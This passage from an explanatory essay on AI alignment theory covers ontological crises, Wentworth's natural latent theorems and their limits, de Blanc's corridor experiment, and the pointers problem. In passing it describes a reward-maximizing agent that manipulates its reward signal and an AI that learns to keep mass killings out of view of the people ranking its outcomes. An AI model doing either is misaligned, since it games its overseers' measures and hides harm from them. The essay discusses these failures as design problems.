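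A factor of 96 is still too large for many uses. In the example with two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias is a stochastic latent with a total error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. A constant latent has a total error of about 3.9 bits, because it has no redundancy error and its mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ share. A factor near 2 would make the guarantee useful in this case.

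The theorem also adds up the three errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one. A stricter version that forbids any increase is false. The counterexample in the comments uses a bit and a noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent can reveal the bit one time in a thousand and otherwise stay blank, which slightly reduces the mediation error and adds only a thousandth of the redundancy error that always revealing the bit would add. A deterministic latent can't reduce the mediation error at all without adding the full redundancy error.

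### When the new model predicts better

Translation is guaranteed only if Alice and Bob also give the observables exactly the same distribution. An agent usually replaces M1 with M2 because M2 predicts better, so the two models give different distributions over the data as a whole. The agent can still apply the theorem to the part of the data on which the models agree, since X need not contain everything the agent observes. But old and new theories often agree only approximately, as Newtonian mechanics and relativity do at low speeds.

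*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample for the case where two agents' distributions agree only approximately. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each assigns the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. The message is a natural latent for Alice, with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is an equally good one for Bob. Their latents differ by a million bits, so a bound on the KL divergence does not give a comparable bound on the difference between latents.

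Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but a single message would almost always be enough to tell which model is right. Two models that had both survived much testing on the same channel would not disagree this much. So the counterexample leaves open whether latents are stable under the much smaller disagreements that remain between well-tested theories.

The post also describes a partial remedy: construct each agent's latent by redrawing every observable from its distribution given the others. These latents satisfy a general bound that weakens as the number of observables grows. Wentworth has acknowledged the gap in discussing the 2025 paper. He says that a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, does work under approximate agreement.

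The maximum-entropy theorem has no such requirement, but it doesn't cover latent variables. In *Maxent and Abstractions*, Wentworth conjectured a connection between the two approaches. Given the high-level variables, the detailed state of a system should follow a maximum-entropy distribution whose features are sums of local terms, and the high-level variables should correspond to the multipliers λ. In a gas, for example, the feature is the total energy of the particles, and the temperature fixes its multiplier. If the conjecture holds widely, an old model's features would indicate its latent variables.

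Wentworth offers two partial arguments. The first starts from his Telephone Theorem, under which each piece of information passing through a long series of layers is, in the limit, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. The repeated mixing should push entropy as high as the conserved averages allow, which gives the maximum-entropy form. But this argument covers only information that travels along a single line, so it doesn't show that the features are sums of local terms. The second argument resamples the variables one at a time, which erases everything except highly redundant information. It does produce local sums, but some variables may be exceptions to the formula. Wentworth also did not know whether the two arguments identify the same abstractions once approximations are allowed.

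### Criticism and the state of the programme

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reviewed Wentworth's work on abstraction in 2023. Soares shared its goal of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, but thought Wentworth overstated the technical results. His main example was a version of the Telephone Theorem. When Soares found a counterexample, Wentworth added a condition that restricted the theorem to systems with infinitely many variables. Soares then found a case where the result in the limit was not the limit of the finite results. He concluded that the theorem could not be used to draw conclusions about a concept like "window", because there are only finitely many windows.

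Wentworth replied that the discussions took place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied, and that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending it to finite approximations. He doubted that this fully explained their different impressions. The theorems in the 2025 paper address the complaint about finite cases, because they cover as few as two observables and have explicit error bounds. The paper does less to address Soares's other complaint, that he couldn't see how the mathematics connected to everyday concepts. The coin is its only example with calculated errors, and its section on intuitive examples contains no formal derivations.

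Wentworth's latest annual plan, *The Plan* (2025), calls natural latents a major foothold and says that the main focus is now the search for the next foothold. One open problem that bears directly on changes of model is that natural latents may indicate which variables should appear in a high-level law but provide little information about the law itself. An agent that found temperature and pressure in its new model would still have to find the equation that relates them. Wentworth also lacks a theory of how trained neural networks represent the structure of their environment. Such a theory would help locate these variables inside a network.

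Gretta Duleba wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that understanding Wentworth's work had been a full-time job since January. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), Duleba objects that the literature relies on a few examples, such as gases, dogs and trees, and ties the mathematics to them too loosely. Duleba proposes to construct latents step by step for a wider range of concepts, starting with a volume of gas, the category of balls and one particular ball. The list also includes dogs in general, a dog called Fido, and monogamy and consciousness, which relate much less directly to physical states.

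## Checking whether values survive the change of model

A new world-model can keep all the old model's correct predictions and still leave an agent without a usable goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He considers an agent with a utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The programmers wrote the function for the states of a model they understood. When the agent switches to a better model, the function has no values for the new states, and the agent can't compare plans until it has a way to translate the function into the new model.

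For example, an agent that learned classical physics might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

The agent would avoid the crisis if its utility depended only on its sensory inputs, which are the same in every model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

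### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's own method covers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to some state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, lists the probability of each observation in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same actions and observations.

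The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution. To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map ψ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to simulate the other:

T₁ˣ ≈ ψT₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣψ for every action x

A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ψ.

Read from right to left, ψT₀ˣφ translates a new state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. De Blanc measures each mismatch by KL divergence and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

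De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the table shows the best φ he found. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, being in the third cell from the left.

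| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1, which is the answer de Blanc considered most plausible. But this case is easy because the agent can see the right end. The goal in the last column is harder. In a corridor of four cells, the third from the left is also the second from the right. In a corridor of five, they are different cells, and the map gives full utility to the second from the right and half to the third from the left. The old utility function doesn't determine whether the agent should want this.

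The maps also simulate the middle of the corridor badly. If the agent steps right from the second of the five cells, it reaches the third, but the translation through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 28 percent. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it isn't practical for large models. Another problem is that φ gives every new state a utility even if the old states it uses never corresponded to anything real.

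### Values that depend on latent variables

People can care about things that don't exist. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person wants more than to believe that ghosts are happy, so an assistant can't satisfy them just by showing them evidence that ghosts are happy. But if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would fulfill that wish.

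Wentworth argues that human values are generally functions of latent variables in people's world-models. Many people care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet, even though no amount of their own data would reveal it. Even a person they see smiling may be in pain. People also cared about each other long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs to these values are not complete physical states.

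The pointers problem is ontology identification for these latent variables, together with the question of what it means for anything to correspond to them. Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment because an AI that tries to help people may predict badly if it uses their world-model, but the things they value may not be defined in a better one.

He also explains why some simple ways around the problem fail. If the AI asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, they will rank a world low when they see mass graves, so the AI may learn to prefer worlds where mass killings stay out of the news. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's model. Watching what people do doesn't reveal enough either, because someone's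 choices don't show how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable for some concepts. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that repeats across the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict others. An alien with a very different world-model could notice this pattern too.

### Which utilities the theorems protect

The checklist below is an inference from Wentworth's theorems, not a published result. His posts don't list which kinds of utility function carry over to a new model under those theorems. The checklist starts with the utility function's input.

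If the utility function is a weighted sum of the old features and the old averages are correct, the expected utility carries over exactly, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. M' keeps those averages, and so does M2 if it already implied them.

If utility is another function of the data, expected utility may change. For example, in the factory where 80 percent of widgets are green and 90 percent ship on time, 75 percent might be both. M2 includes only the share that ship on time. M' includes both shares and treats the two properties as independent, so it predicts that 72 percent of widgets are both.

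| What the owner values | True average | M2 | M' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points for green plus 1 for on time | 2.50 | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| 1 point if a widget is both green and on time | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 1 point if a widget is green, on time or both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In the last row, M' predicts the data better than M2 but gets the expected utility wrong, while M2 gets it right by luck. Better prediction still limits the possible error. Pinsker's inequality says that the error in the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the model's divergence from the truth in nats. This limit is 0.33 for M2 and 0.11 for M'. It grows in proportion to the range of the utility function, so it is a weak guarantee for an agent that cares about rare disasters.

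A simple remedy is to treat the utility function as one of the old features and record its average. M' will then reproduce that average exactly. The agent has to do this while it still has the data, because if it knows only the average shares of green widgets and of on-time widgets, the share that are both could be anywhere from 70 to 80 percent.

If the agent values a latent variable, the maximum-entropy theorem gives no guarantee, because it concerns only the distribution over observations. The theorem on natural latents applies if the valued variable is approximately a natural latent, the two models agree about the relevant observations, and the new model has a variable that explains the link between those observations. The uncertainty bound then limits how often the agent will misjudge what it values. For the median in the coin example, the bound of about 0.12 bits means the best guess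 is wrong at most 6 percent of the time.

A stranger's happiness can't meet these conditions if the observations include only what the person who cares about it will see. It might meet them if the observations include the stranger's own words and behaviour. Even when a variable meets the conditions, a value attached to it may not carry over. An old model may use a ghost to explain why a door slams and a candle goes out at the same moment. If the ghost variable is a natural latent in that model, the new model must contain the same information, perhaps as a variable for draughts. The theorem would preserve the variable's predictive role, but a wish for ghosts to be happy would make no sense applied to draughts.

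Even if a counterpart is guaranteed to exist, the agent must find it. Wentworth describes a test for candidates in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024). Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a neural network. Suppose a researcher finds activity in the network that makes the first 100 numbers approximately independent of the next 100. That activity must encode the die's bias, possibly mixed with other information. If the researcher can also estimate the activity from either set of 100 numbers alone, the activity encodes almost nothing else. The test can confirm a candidate, but it doesn't show the researcher where in the network to look.

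### Actions, morals and what counts as data

Expected utilities also have to guide action. In the comments on the maximum-entropy post, a reader asked Wentworth whether "it all adds up to normality" extends to practical conclusions. Some people use the phrase to argue that it still makes sense to worry about death and try to prevent suffering even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. The reader suspected that the proof didn't imply this.

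Wentworth thought a proof similar to that of the Correspondence Theorem might imply part of the claim that values survive a change of model. If the old model describes a goal and the possible actions in high-level terms and correctly identifies the best action, the corresponding action should also be best under a more detailed model that reduces to the old one. He added that this depends on how the agent learns what happens when someone intervenes.

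In the factory example, about 94 percent of green widgets ship on time, compared with 90 percent of all widgets. If the courier gives priority to green widgets, painting every widget green might raise the overall share to 94 percent. But if green widgets come from a faster production line, painting the others won't change the overall share. Both explanations fit the same distribution, so a model can satisfy the maximum-entropy theorem and still lead the owner to a bad decision. This is a practical consequence of a limit Wentworth conceded, that features are an imperfect substitute for causal structure.

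The reader who had asked about practical conclusions pointed out that new theories almost always change some of them, as relativity did for the design of rockets and satellites. The reader suggested checking for abnormal conclusions instead, since a theory that seems to lead to paralysis or fanaticism is probably wrong. Wentworth basically agreed and stated a narrower claim. If people have tried two interventions and one worked better by some high-level measure, the new model must reproduce that result. If the new model leads to a different recommendation from the old one, the reason should be something the old model predicted less well.

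Wentworth said that the answer for morality depends on what one assumes about it, and that he generally tries not to think about morality directly. He prefers to ask what he wants the world to be like. LessWrong's wiki entry on Egan's law applies a weaker form of the principle to ethics, under which ethical debates should generally end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies, not why you should. That rule may be sensible, but neither of Wentworth's theorems supports it, because both assume that the old model's claims are correct facts about a distribution. Someone who wants a moral judgement to survive the change of model has to impose it as a separate requirement.

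The reader also asked what counts as data. Some people would insist that their data include the fact that they are looking at a table and "not a simulated table". Wentworth said that he mostly ignores this objection because he can build an AI or model a biological or economic system without answering it. The reader thought that it did matter for aligning an AI, since the designers have to decide what the AI's data are, and disputes about consciousness often come down to that decision. In the theorem, this decision is the choice of X. If X contains only what people see and touch, a real table and a perfect simulation produce the same X, and no feature can distinguish them. Anyone who cares about the difference therefore values a latent variable that the observations don't determine.

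### Are the things people value natural latents?

Wentworth expects natural latents can account for most things people have words for, such as cars, trees, rolling and the colour orange, but he doesn't expect each word to match a single latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes more complicated structures made of several latents, some of which meet the conditions only once others are known. He had not yet worked these structures out.

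His best example, in *The Plan*, is again a box of gas, in which every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only facts that still help predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the physics of the gas and not from the design of the observer's mind. Someone who values a warm room therefore values something that any good model of the air is likely to contain.

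A commenter on *The Plan* accepts that such abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on the architecture of a particular mind. On this view, "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural concepts for humans but less natural for an AI. The commenter also doubts that giving an AI these concepts would be enough. People decide what to value in new situations as they learn more and reflect, and how they do this may also depend on how human minds work.

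An AI that predicts human behaviour would have good reason to represent love, because love links what people say, how they spend their time and whom they grieve for. The objection therefore doesn't show that an AI would lack the concept. It is less clear that love satisfies the redundancy condition, since people can declare love without feeling it or feel it without showing it, and no single kind of evidence is conclusive. Even a variable that perfectly summarizes past human behaviour might not determine whether, for example, a person can love a machine. The objection is therefore strongest for new cases, where an agent with a new world-model would most need guidance. Evidence that current AI systems share human concepts wouldn't answer it, since these systems learn largely from text and pictures that people made.

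Other commenters questioned later steps in Wentworth's plan to find a suitable concept inside an AI and redirect the AI's planning towards it. One said that a system may contain a concept that nobody can locate, and that sharing a mind's architecture helps only with having the concept, not with locating it. Another argued that values are spread throughout a mind. This commenter doubted that any small edit could make a person spend 50 years on a desert island working on one mathematical problem, because the person would keep asking why they were bothering. A third replied that people can easily make good plans for goals they don't have, so the ability to plan may be largely separate from the goals, at least over short periods.

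Old concepts can also survive individually while the relations between them change. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, because depth is a third variable, which the traveller's ontology lacks.

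Parisini and colleagues developed a score for this kind of conflict and tested it in simulations. They trained models to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance, and gave the interpretable model only the two polar distances as concepts. They then compared these concepts with features that another network had learned without labels. Across 50 simulations of each kind, the score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, as it should be. They had to weight the comparison by what mattered to the prediction, because an ordinary geometric comparison did not reliably distinguish the two.

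An agent could use a score like this to detect that its old ontology is missing something its values depend on. Suppose the traveller's goal is to move north, and the old utility function rewards getting closer to the North Pole and farther from the South Pole as if these were the same thing. Both distances have exact counterparts in the new model, but the traveller still has to decide whether diving counts as progress. The third cell in de Blanc's corridor raises the same difficulty, because two descriptions of a goal that agreed in the old model disagree in the new one.
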